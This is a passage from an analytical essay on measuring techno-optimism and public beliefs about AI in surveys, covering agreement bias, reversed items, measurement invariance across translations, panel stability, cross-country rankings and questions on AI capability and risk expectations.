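The same amount of bias would produce a correlation of 0.20 between responses to a complaint about technology and responses to a statement in favor of regulating AI, even if the underlying opinions were unrelated. Many genuine findings in survey research are no larger than that.

Agreement bias affects questions about technology. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) reports this bias in answers to agree-disagree items on science and technology from a 1992 Eurobarometer experiment. The bias was stronger among women, older people and the less educated, and controlling for it greatly improved the items' apparent validity. Offering a middle answer reduced random error but did not affect the bias.

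Agreement bias may also have affected Bann and Schwerin's results. People who believed in lucky numbers scored higher than others on both the promise of science and reservations about it. The survey measured all three with agree-or-disagree statements, so a readiness to agree would explain the whole pattern. Women and less educated people also had more reservations, and O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues found both groups to be among the most prone to agreeing, so part of that gap may be an artifact. But men and more educated people scored higher on promise, which is the reverse of what agreement bias would produce, so that difference is probably real.

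### Using reversed items

Reversed items are the usual way to detect agreement bias. For example, a scale might have four statements, two in favor of technology and two against, with agreement rated from 1 to 5. A consistent enthusiast answers 5, 5, 1 and 1, and a consistent critic answers 1, 1, 5 and 5, so both have a raw average of 3. Someone who answers 4 to everything has a raw average of 4, and the excess over 3 measures how readily they agree. After the researcher reverse-scores the two unfavorable items, this person's answers become 4, 4, 2 and 2. These average 3, so the bias cancels out and the person scores as neither an enthusiast nor a critic.

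Stein and colleagues set out to write equal numbers of positive and negative items partly for this reason. But balancing the items protects only the total score from the bias. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that a balanced personality test still needed a separate factor for the tendency to agree when the researchers modeled the individual items. So the bias could be one reason a single factor didn't fit the Polish answers.

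A statistical remedy is to add a factor that raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount, regardless of what the items are about. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* calls this a random intercept model and notes that it makes sense only for scales with reversed items. If optimism and skepticism still form two factors after this correction, the case for treating them as separate is stronger. Researchers can also replace agree-disagree questions with ones whose answer options are written for the particular question. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) discusses such options. The World Values Survey uses them when it asks whether the world is better or worse off because of science and technology.

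In the short set of questions for a policy survey, the optimism questions all run in one direction and the four techno-skepticism items all run in the other, so a researcher who finds two factors can't tell whether they come from opinions or from wording. Adding two reversed statements, such as "I am confident about where technology is leading," would help. If people's answers to that statement are the reverse of their answers to the skepticism items, the skepticism factor measures an opinion. If the statement groups with the optimism items instead, wording could be responsible, or skepticism may just be the opposite of optimism. The random intercept model can help decide between these explanations.

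### Life optimism, personality and trust

People who expect good things from technology may simply be optimistic in general. Edison and Geissler (2003), in *Measuring attitudes towards general technology*, found in a study of 605 people that those with a positive attitude to new technology tended to be optimists. This doesn't make the two the same, but a survey needs to measure life optimism separately so that the researcher can compare people who are equally hopeful about life but differ in what they expect from technology.

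Approval of science seems to reflect more than a cheerful outlook. *The Relationship Between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics center for science and engineering, compared people's views on whether scientific research does more good or harm with their views on how dangerous water pollution is. A one-point rise on the five-point research scale went with a shift of less than 0.01 points on the pollution scale. If cheerfulness explained approval of science, people who approved more should also have been less worried about pollution. This evidence is weak, because people who admire science may also take scientists' warnings about pollution more seriously, which could cancel out the effect of cheerfulness.

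Openness to experience, the personality trait of being curious and imaginative, is another plausible source of enthusiasm for new technology. In a study of 298 people, Stein and colleagues expected openness to predict liking AI, but found that agreeableness and younger age did instead. People prone to conspiracy beliefs viewed AI more negatively. The study measured attitudes toward AI rather than technology in general, so openness might still be related to techno-optimism. The link with conspiracy beliefs is one more reason to check that the techno-skepticism item on profits doesn't merely measure distrust of big companies.

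Risk aversion could be confused with techno-skepticism, since a cautious person has reasons to worry about anything new. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites the US survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues as showing that both shape attitudes to AI. Separating them is particularly important when the outcome is a view on policy, because a cautious techno-optimist might still want safety tests before each release.

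Trust in scientists can also change while views of science and technology do not. In *Citizen attitudes toward science and technology, 1957–2020*, Miller, Laspra and colleagues (2024) used 63 years of US survey data to build a two-dimensional measure of attitudes to science and technology. They found that trust in scientific expertise polarized during the first Trump administration, but public support for science did not fall between 2016 and 2020. Trust and support could still be correlated among individuals. A survey on AI should measure both, since someone who trusts experts may want AI slowed down because some experts say it is dangerous.

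### Ideology and three kinds of optimism in Toronto

Mansell and colleagues' test covers both politics and AI. It uses a survey that the research company Vox Pop Labs ran in Toronto from June 26 to July 13, 2023, after a mayoral election. About 5,400 unpaid respondents completed it. They said whether they supported or opposed the use of AI in general, and whether they thought it should be encouraged or restricted. They also reported how they voted in the 2021 federal election and placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

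To measure optimism, the researchers used the statement "In general, I am optimistic about", followed by "the future", "technology" or "artificial intelligence". Each respondent rated one randomly chosen version on a five-point scale. The models controlled for age, gender, education, income, employment, internet use, political interest, and knowledge of AI.

| Optimistic about | Coefficient for conservative ideology | Standard error | Respondents |
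|---|---|---|---|
| The future | 0.071 | 0.046 | 577 |
| Technology | 0.016 | 0.042 | 631 |
| AI | 0.158 | 0.043 | 619 |

People one standard deviation further to the right were on average 0.158 standard deviations more optimistic about AI, but barely more optimistic about technology. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for technology could lie between about −0.07 and 0.10 standard deviations, so any relationship between optimism about technology and left-right ideology was weak in this group.

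The gap between the technology and AI coefficients is 0.142, about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This suggests that people distinguish questions about technology from questions about AI. The gap between the AI and future coefficients is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

Optimism about technology was still related to politics. Voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party were less optimistic about both technology (−0.214) and AI (−0.222), while voters for the center-left Liberals were more optimistic about both (0.181 and 0.109). A left-right scale would not capture these differences, so researchers should control for party as well as ideology.

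No respondent rated their optimism about both technology and AI, so the study can't measure how closely the two go together in the same person. A single item given in one sitting also can't be used to estimate reliability or check for agreement bias. The phrase "optimistic about technology" is ambiguous too, since one respondent may take it to mean that technology will do good and another that it will advance quickly.

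The sample also limits the conclusions. People chose to take part, about 63% of those who gave an ideology placed themselves between 0 and 3, and only about 10% had voted Conservative. The results can't show how optimistic Torontonians are, and conservatives elsewhere may differ from the few who answered this survey. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the three statements fair within the sample.

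Mansell and colleagues also conclude that all three kinds of optimism mediate the effect of political preferences on attitudes to AI. This is doubtful for ideology and optimism about technology, which were almost unrelated. The researchers seem to have inferred mediation because the coefficients for political preferences stopped being significant once optimism was in the model. But only about one in seven of the people in the original ideology model had rated their optimism about technology, and a sample that much smaller makes standard errors about 2.7 times as large. The coefficient of ideology for supporting AI was 0.039, with a standard error of 0.015, so the smaller sample alone would have made it non-significant.

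### Whether the explanation is circular

Mansell and colleagues looked at politics because they consider it tautological to explain support for AI by techno-optimism, and think doing so gives "little insight into the causes of attitude variation about AI". They want to know why some people are optimistic.

When the outcome is liking AI, a techno-optimism scale partly measures what it is meant to predict, because some respondents will have AI in mind when they answer a question about technology. Calling the prediction tautological is still too strong, because it could be false. People may approve of technology and dislike AI, as many Americans evidently do.

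The largest recent study of such a relationship is open to this objection. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of whether people judged AI good or bad for humanity. Comparing these two attitudes is close to asking people whether technology is good and then whether AI is good. Flanders and Nungsari nevertheless call the attitudes "related but distinct", and they have some evidence, since the group of countries they describe as religious and traditional had the most favorable average view of AI without being especially optimistic about science.

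The objection is weaker for policy views. A techno-optimist might oppose mandatory safety tests because they delay the benefits of AI. Another might favor them because she has high hopes for AI and fears an accident would turn the public against it. Both positions are consistent with believing that technology does more good than harm, so a survey of which is more common among optimists would provide information that the definition of techno-optimism doesn't.

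People who are enthusiastic about AI sometimes support a policy governing it more than critics do. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), 87% of participants who were more excited than concerned about AI supported a policy on its use for medical advice, compared with 54% of those who were more concerned than excited. The researchers measured feelings about AI, not techno-optimism, and some of the concerned participants may have opposed the policy because they didn't want AI to give medical advice at all.

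The Toronto results also show that a group's policy views can differ from how much it likes AI. Conservative voters' support for using AI was about average, at −0.027 with a standard error of 0.044, although the paper's text calls their lower support significant. But they were more inclined than average to say that AI should be encouraged (0.152). The reply to the objection is weaker for some policy questions than for others, because "Should AI be encouraged?" is closer to a question about liking AI than "Should companies have to test AI before releasing it?" is.

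### Item overlap

The objection is strongest when the techno-optimism score itself includes questions about AI. A hypothetical score shows how much this overlap can distort a result.

Suppose the score averages two parts, each rescaled to have the same average and spread. The part about technology in general correlates 0.10 with support for faster AI development. The part about AI correlates 0.45 with it, and the two parts correlate 0.50 with each other. The correlation between the whole score and the outcome is

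(0.10 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.55 / 1.73 ≈ 0.32.

Squaring these correlations shows that the whole score explains about 10% of the variance in support, while the general part alone explains 1% and the AI part alone about 20%. If the researcher called the whole score "techno-optimism", the general attitude would seem to explain ten times as much of the variance as it does. Most of the score's predictive power comes from the AI part, which predicts support better on its own. Checking reliability wouldn't reveal the problem, because two parts that correlate at 0.50 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.67, which is ordinary for a short scale.

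The same arithmetic applies to Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's scale. If its AI part correlated 0.45 with the outcome, the other two parts 0.10 each, and every pair of parts 0.50, the whole score would still correlate with the outcome at 0.27. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff report that their general orientation predicts attitudes to technology policies and support for contentious actions against technology companies. To show that a general disposition is responsible, they would need to drop the social media part when the policy concerns social media and the AI part when it concerns AI. According to their article in DC Journal, 40% of Americans see AI as a threat to humanity and 33% do not. Whether people see AI as a threat bears directly on whether they want it regulated, whatever they think of other technologies.

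A study's labels can hide the same fault. Ćuk and Batarelo Kokić (2026), in *Techno-optimism or Thoughtful Scepticism*, asked Croatian secondary school students about human enhancement technologies and named the favorable factor "techno-optimism". A student could score high on it by welcoming such enhancements while disliking most other technology. Mansell and colleagues describe all three of their optimism questions as measures of "technological optimism", including the ones about AI and the future. A reader who took the AI question's result of 0.158 as the result for techno-optimism would conclude that conservatives in the survey were more techno-optimistic, although the question about technology itself gave 0.016.

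## Checking that scores hold over time and across countries

If techno-optimism is a disposition, people's rank order should be fairly stable, so a person who is more optimistic than her neighbors this year should usually still be more optimistic next year. The average doesn't have to be stable, since everyone could grow gloomier after bad news. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. If they score 1, 2 and 3 a year later, their rank order is the same, although the average has fallen by a point. If they score 4, 3 and 2 instead, the average is the same, but the most and least optimistic have swapped places.

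To show that people keep their rank order, researchers have to question the same people again, either once after a short interval (a retest) or repeatedly over months or years (a panel). To follow the average, they can question a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section). They also need to check whether the items still form the same factors, because otherwise a score may not mean the same thing at both dates. They can do this with either design if every round includes several items.

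### Whether people keep their places

*Adaptation of Affinity for Technology Interaction Scale to Turkish Culture* (Demir and Çüm, 2023) reports a retest correlation of 0.94 for the Turkish version of the ATI, which measures how much people seek out intensive interaction with technical systems. A retest correlation should roughly equal the scale's reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's true scores on the two occasions. The Turkish version has an alpha of 0.90, so its retest correlation should be about 0.90 even if nobody had changed. Chance may explain the excess, since the researchers used four different groups of respondents. People may also have remembered their first answers and repeated them, errors included.

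The other retest figure, Hepler and Albarracín's 0.86 over a month, is for a scale of people's general tendency to like things. Neither scale measures beliefs about what technology does to society. Parasuraman and Colby say that technology readiness does not vary in the short term or change suddenly in response to a stimulus. But a researcher who wants to explain views on AI needs scores that are stable over years, because AI and the public debate about it have changed so much within a few years.

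A panel with three rounds can separate real change from random error. Suppose a techno-optimism score correlates 0.56 between the first and second years, 0.56 between the second and third, and 0.45 between the first and third. Random error weakens all three correlations equally, however long the interval, while real change accumulates. So the extra drop over two years must come from real change. If reliability is the same each year and each year's change is unrelated to earlier changes, the reliability is

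0.56 × 0.56 / 0.45 ≈ 0.70,

and the correlation between true scores a year apart is 0.45 / 0.56 ≈ 0.80. A researcher who had only the first two rounds might have taken 0.56 as a sign that people's attitudes were quite unstable.

Panels would also help research on AI opinion more generally. A review of that research, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), found a lack of high-quality tracking studies and too little use of validated measures. Adding a few techno-optimism questions to a panel that already asks about AI would be a cheap way to address both problems.

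### American attitudes since 1957

The longest record of general attitudes to science and technology comes from repeated cross-sectional surveys in the US. Miller and colleagues based their two-dimensional measure on these surveys, and confirmatory factor analysis showed that the measure was relatively stable from 1957 to 2020. According to Michigan State University's account of the study, Americans also consistently expressed high appreciation of the benefits of science and technology and relatively low apprehension about the dangers.

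Over the same period, Americans acquired personal computers, the internet and smartphones. General approval lasted through these changes, which suggests it doesn't depend much on which technologies are current. The questions may also have been too abstract for any particular technology to affect the answers.

The two dimensions had different predictors in 2016, which is another reason to score them separately. Interest in science, college-level science courses and education were the strongest predictors of appreciation, while fundamentalist religious belief was by far the strongest predictor of apprehension. If the apprehension score included the question about depending too much on science and not enough on faith, some of its relationship with fundamentalist belief exists because that question also measures religious belief.

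None of this shows that individuals' views are stable. Someone who was 18 in 1957 was 81 in 2020, so the first and last surveys sampled almost entirely different generations. Even over four years, the average could hold steady while millions of Americans lost faith in technology and millions of others gained it.

However, repeated cross-sections can show that individuals must have changed. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of Americans with high trust in scientific expertise rose from 23% to 58%, and the share with low trust rose from 3% to 13%, so the share with neither high nor low trust fell from 74% to 29%. Too few people die or come of age in four years to explain a fall of 45 percentage points, so more than a third of adults must have changed category. Trust in experts was evidently much less stable than appreciation of science appeared to be.

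### When the technology in a question gets old

A score can also drift because its questions become dated. The original Technology Readiness Index included the statement "I do not consider it safe to do any kind of financial business online." The share of Americans who agreed fell from 58% in 1999 to 50% in 2004 and 38% in 2009. A short version of the index rose from 100 to 103 between 1999 and 2009, and Parasuraman and Colby attribute the rise to such items. A person with the same attitude to new technology in both years could have scored higher in 2009 because online banking had gone from unusual to ordinary.

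The factors changed a little as well. When Parasuraman and Colby repeated their analysis of the 36 original items with 2012 data, they again found four factors, but seven items had moved to a different factor. For example, "I find new technologies to be mentally stimulating" moved from optimism to innovativeness. The researchers had reworded 11 of the 36 items, so they can't tell how much of this movement came from changes in the public.

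Questions about technology in general don't become outdated the way questions about specific technologies do, but what people picture when they hear "technology" can change. If more respondents now think of AI, the average answer could fall without any change in their attitudes to other technology. The score would also predict AI policy views better, because it would partly be measuring attitudes to AI. Researchers can check for this by asking some respondents, after they answer, which technologies they had in mind.

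### Europeans and robots

Attitudes to one technology can change much faster than Miller and colleagues' averages did. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel (2019) analyzed Eurobarometer interviews with 80,396 people in 27 countries from 2012, 2014 and 2017. They combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9: whether people viewed robots positively, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether robots are necessary for work too hard or dangerous for humans.

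The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 5.79 in 2017, or about 0.21 standard deviations. Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell further, by 0.30 standard deviations, and nearly all of that drop came after 2014. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news coverage of robots replacing workers may have been responsible. They note that the declines are about as large as the changes researchers typically produce when they try to shift people's attitudes.

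A general loss of faith in technology probably doesn't explain the decline, because it should have made people less comfortable with other uses of robots too. But comfort with being operated on by a robot rose by 0.09 standard deviations. People seem to have changed their minds about robots at work in particular, which fits the belief hypothesis better than the disposition hypothesis. However, each survey round had new respondents, so the data can't show whether the people who liked robots most in 2012 still liked them most in 2017, despite the decline.

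### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

Gnambs and Appel could compare countries and years because their scale had approximate *measurement invariance*, meaning that its items related to the underlying attitude in nearly the same way in every group. The usual model of an answer to one item is

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers usually set zero at one group's average. They fit the model to all groups at once, then add restrictions one at a time and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

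Researchers first require the same items to belong to the same factors in each group, which is called *configural* invariance. If this model fits, the groups organize their opinions in the same way, but researchers can't yet compare any numbers between them.

Next, researchers require equal loadings, or *metric* invariance, which means that a given difference in attitude produces the same difference in answers in every group. They can then test whether techno-optimism has a stronger effect on support for AI regulation in Germany than in Japan.

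*Scalar* invariance also requires equal intercepts. People with the same attitude then give the same answers on average, regardless of group, so researchers can use average scores to say whether one country is more optimistic than another. Some researchers also require equal error variances, which is *strict* invariance.

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of the scale, and all three main steps succeeded. It used several fit measures, including the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit. The index was 0.974 with the same structure, 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts. Researchers commonly tolerate a fall of up to 0.01 at each step, so the two versions' average scores can be compared.

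*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reached only the second step. The researchers gave a 26-item scale to 927 people in English, German or Italian, and found equal loadings but not equal intercepts. They could therefore study in each language whether people who find robots more transparent also trust them more, but could not conclude from a higher Italian average that Italians find robots more transparent.

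A study of whether techno-optimism predicts AI policy views therefore does not need equal intercepts if it looks at differences between people within each country. Comparing *R²* between countries takes more care, because *R²* also depends on how reliable the scale is in each country. If the true correlation were 0.40 in two countries, but the scale's reliability were 0.85 in one and 0.55 in the other, the scale would explain about 14% of the variance in the first and 9% in the second. Readers could mistake this difference for evidence that techno-optimism matters more in the first country.

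### How one translated item creates a false difference

Suppose a scale has four favorable statements, each rated from 1 to 5, and people in Country A and Country B are equally optimistic about technology. In Country A, every statement averages 3.5. In Country B, three statements also average 3.5, but "Technology makes life better" averages 4.3 because its translation means "Technology can make life better," which even many skeptics accept.

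| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Technology makes life better | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Second statement | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Third statement | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fourth statement | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Country B now looks more optimistic by 0.2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the false difference is about 0.29 standard deviations, larger than the five-year drop in how favorably Europeans viewed robots. With 1,000 respondents per country, the difference is more than six times its standard error, and a larger sample would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

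The test for equal intercepts would detect this problem. If people in Country B really were more optimistic, their average scores should be higher on all four items, by amounts that depend on the items' loadings, but they are higher on only one. The researcher could then let that item's intercept differ between countries and compare the countries using the other three items.

The test would not detect a fault that affected every item. If people in Country B agreed more readily with statements of any kind, all four averages would rise together, and the rise would look like greater optimism in the model. Reversed items would expose the problem, so they are even more useful in an international survey than in a national one.

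### What happened to real translations

Translators have had similar trouble with the ATI. Two of its items begin "It is enough for me", which in English expresses contentment. According to *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the Chinese Adaption* (2025), the Korean wording can suggest that the person has already worked hard and doesn't need to try any more. In the Korean version, those two items formed a separate factor.

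The Chinese version also split into two factors. Among 102 people in Beijing, a single factor fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.672, compared with 0.926 for two factors. The second factor consisted of the three reversed items. The researchers suggest that Chinese respondents may distinguish active engagement with technology from passive interest in it, or that the reversed wording alone may have created the second factor. Reversed wording is the more likely explanation, because the two Korean items that formed their own factor were also reversed, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

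Other scales have lost factors in translation. The original TAP has four parts, but the Hungarian version that Volosin and colleagues used has three, because dependence and vulnerability merged. The four parts of the Technology Readiness Index became two in Hungarian, one positive and one negative. A researcher can't compare Hungarian and American averages for dependence on technology if it can't be separated from vulnerability in the Hungarian answers. But Celik and Aybas (2024) kept all four parts of TAP in Turkey and found strict invariance across gender, age and income.

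The Technophobia Scale changed even more. It began with 16 items in five parts, and the Chinese version has 13 items in three, so total scores have different ranges. Its developers dropped two items that correlated too weakly with the rest and one that had multiple meanings. "Cybernetic revolt" is no longer a separate part, and "privacy concerns" is a new one.

Results from the Chinese version also show why high reliability doesn't prove that a translation is good. *Technophobia and Its Associated Factors Among Registered Nurses in China* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.984 among 1,559 nurses, which implies an average correlation of about 0.83 between items. At least a quarter of the nurses scored 13, the lowest possible score, which means they strongly disagreed with every statement. The median was 26 and the upper quartile 39, the scores a nurse would get by answering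 every statement with a 2 or a 3, respectively. Many nurses probably gave the same answer to every statement, which would raise alpha even if the translation were poor.

The evidence for the original Technology Readiness Index is more encouraging. Elliott, Meng and Hall (2009), in *Technology Readiness Index (TRI)*, judged it valid across the cultures they compared, and *Demographics, attitudes, and technology readiness* reached the same conclusion with probability samples from the United States and Chile. *Refinement of the technology readiness index scale* tested invariance across cultures for a 16-item version, but that version is not TRI 2.0, which also has 16 items. All five of TRI 2.0's new items are among the eight that measure optimism and insecurity, the parts most relevant to techno-optimism, so the original index's good results abroad provide little evidence about those parts.

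Demir and Çüm found strict invariance for the ATI across age and gender groups in Turkey. Researchers can therefore compare the scores of younger and older Turks, but would need a separate invariance test to compare Turks with Germans.

### Country rankings of enthusiasm for AI

A valid ranking of countries by enthusiasm for AI requires equal intercepts, which can't be tested with a single question. The polling company Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited, and whether they make them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 29% of Britons were excited in 2026 and 62% were nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the countries for nervousness. A country's higher nervousness figure could mean that its people are more nervous, or that the translated question is easier to agree with.

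Agreement bias can't explain the British result, because it should push a country's figures for excitement and nervousness in the same direction. Britain is high on nervousness and low on excitement. Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes much of this bias and gives −33 points for Britain, compared with roughly zero for the average country.

Subtracting one emotion from the other would be wrong for measuring how strongly people feel, because many feel both. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, on average across the countries, 56% of people under 35 were excited and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% were both.

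Agreement bias is harder to rule out for some results from Southeast Asia. *Public Opinion* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes the region's countries as among the most optimistic about AI and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI would agree too, so the question is a poor measure of optimism even without agreement bias.

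Online samples can also distort country rankings. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries where many people lack internet access, those it reaches tend to be more urban and educated than the rest of the population. Suppose 60% of a country is online, and 70% of those people are excited about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. The survey result would be 70%, but the true figure would be 58%. In a country where nearly everyone is online, this error would be close to zero.

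Some of the differences between countries are probably real. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several large surveys and finds that Southeast Asia is consistently the most optimistic region, while North America and Europe are more skeptical. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that people in China and India were often more positive than Americans and Britons. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries, based on Gallup's 37-country survey. These surveys are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction, though several may have unrepresentative samples.

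People may also have good reasons to differ. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which discusses its 2025 survey of 30 countries, reports that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook. Someone in a fast-growing economy may reasonably expect more from a new technology than someone whose wages have stagnated. But people can be optimistic about AI in one respect and not in another. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries.

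The broad contrast between Southeast Asia and the West is therefore more believable than any country's exact place in the ranking. But the ranking measures attitudes to AI, and may not match a ranking by techno-optimism. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people to rate several technologies and comparing their ratings of AI with the rest, since a habit of giving high ratings would affect them all. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that only 10.4% compared countries, while 28.3% covered the United States.

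### Why countries are not like persons

A pattern across countries may not hold among the people in them. Gnambs and Appel found that views of robots were more favorable in European countries with a larger share of people over 65. Where that share was 2.5 percentage points higher, attitudes were about 0.22 standard deviations more favorable. But a person's own age made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that people of all ages in an aging society can see the need for help with care work.

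Relationships found by comparing people may not hold over time either. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that in the 2014 Eurobarometer, 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those without. But the European average for favorable views declined between 2012 and 2014, even though only Germany recorded a fall in use. Wider use may therefore not make robots more popular, and people who already like robots may be more likely to use them.

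The same thing could happen with techno-optimism and AI policy. Suppose average optimism in three countries is 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and support for regulating AI is 50%, 60% and 70%. Across countries, support for regulation rises with optimism. But within each country, a person who is one point more optimistic might be 5 percentage points less likely to support it. People in the more optimistic countries might trust their governments more to regulate well, which would raise support among optimists and pessimists alike.

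Differences between countries also accounted for only about 5% of the variance in general views of robots in Gnambs and Appel's data. The rest was between people in the same country.

A researcher with international data can separate the two relationships by subtracting each country's average optimism from its residents' scores, then using the adjusted scores and the country average as separate predictors of policy views. The estimate for the adjusted scores shows whether people who are more optimistic than their compatriots hold different views. Subtraction also removes the error from a mistranslated item if the error shifts every score in that country by the same amount. The error would still affect the estimate for the country averages, which would be imprecise anyway with only 20 or 30 countries.

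## Measuring beliefs about AI and views on AI policy

A researcher can fairly compare techno-optimism with beliefs about AI only by measuring both equally well. Random error weakens correlations, so if the researcher measures beliefs with one vague question and techno-optimism with a reliable scale, techno-optimism might seem to predict policy views better simply because it was measured better.

A poor measure of policy views does a different kind of damage. It weakens both predictors, so neither seems to explain much.

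### Six beliefs about AI

A person may think that AI is already very capable but of no use to her, or that an AI disaster is unlikely but would be terrible. A single question about whether AI is good or bad can't record either opinion, so a survey needs separate questions for at least six beliefs.

| Belief | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Can AI today do each of these tasks as well as a skilled professional? (A list from easy to very hard) | Yes, no, don't know |
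| Expected capability and timing | When, if ever, will AI be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize? | Already, by 2028, by 2030, by 2040, later, never, don't know |
| Probability of harm | What is the chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people in the next 20 years? | 0% to 100%, don't know |
| Severity of harm | If such a disaster happened, how many people would it most likely kill? | Five steps, from "a few thousand" to "everyone" |
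| Benefit to self | Will AI make your own life better or worse over the next ten years? | Five steps, from "much better" to "much worse" |
| Benefit to society | Will AI make life better or worse for most people in this country over the next ten years? | The same five steps |

Most surveys ask how worried people are about a harm, which combines how likely they think it is with how severe they think it would be. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for its Public Record. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), respondents rated their worry about 20 possible harms on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, at 64%, and far more people worried about criminal use and surveillance than about AI running out of control. Respondents may have thought a loss of control was unlikely or not very serious, and a worry rating can't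 distinguish the two. The distinction matters for policy because someone who sees a small chance of disaster has more reason to support strict limits than someone who sees a small chance of minor harm.

Surveys of experts more often ask for probabilities. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. A researcher who answers 10% thinks humanity will probably be fine, so she would disagree with the statement that AI will destroy humankind. If a questionnaire offered only that statement, she would look unworried, even though a 10% chance of extinction is a good reason to want strict rules. Percentages are harder for the general public, and some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea, so the question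 needs a "don't know" option.

People can also expect AI to affect society differently from how it affects them. Dreksler and colleagues found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years, but that people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. Expectations can also differ from one social benefit to another. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an index of six statements about AI, based on a CivicScience poll of over 7,300 US adults in October 2026. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. The overall score of 42 out of 100 does not show this difference, and the two expectations could lead to opposite views on policy. A survey with room for more questions should therefore ask about economic growth and jobs separately.

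Questions about the future can also combine too many predictions, which makes them harder to answer and to report than questions about single tasks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a series of surveys with separate rounds on AI progress, its use in science and its adoption, but one question offered whole scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, according to the post *Introducing LEAP*, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, shortens years of research to days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. An expert who expects AI to outcompete software engineers but not to write such novels has no obvious answer. The post reports that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but a reader replied that it had misreported the responses.

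### Agreement about today and disagreement about 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults' expectations for AI on individual tasks with those of Anthropic staff, who build and use advanced AI every day. The details here come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In August 2026, 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions. One set asked when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. Respondents were to consider only what was technically possible, regardless of whether any company would use AI for the task.

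The responding staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. A researcher who had asked only about present capability would have concluded that the groups held similar beliefs about AI.

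The two groups also had similar views about the consequences of automation. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues' data suggest that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how those capabilities would affect jobs. A policy survey should likewise ask about capabilities and consequences separately.

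US adults and Anthropic staff agree about what AI can do today but disagree about how much it helps. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. When the researchers entered everyone's answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contributed more to that gap than any other belief. It would be useful to add a question on time saved to the six in the table, at least for people who have jobs.

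Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers when calculating the 39%. The share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was therefore between about 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The US sample also came from an online panel that anyone can join. Neither problem could plausibly produce a gap of 52 percentage points, but the staff also differ from the public in many other ways, very probably including their general attitude to technology. The gap therefore can't show whether the staff's forecasts came from experience with AI or from a disposition that led them to work at an AI company in the first place.

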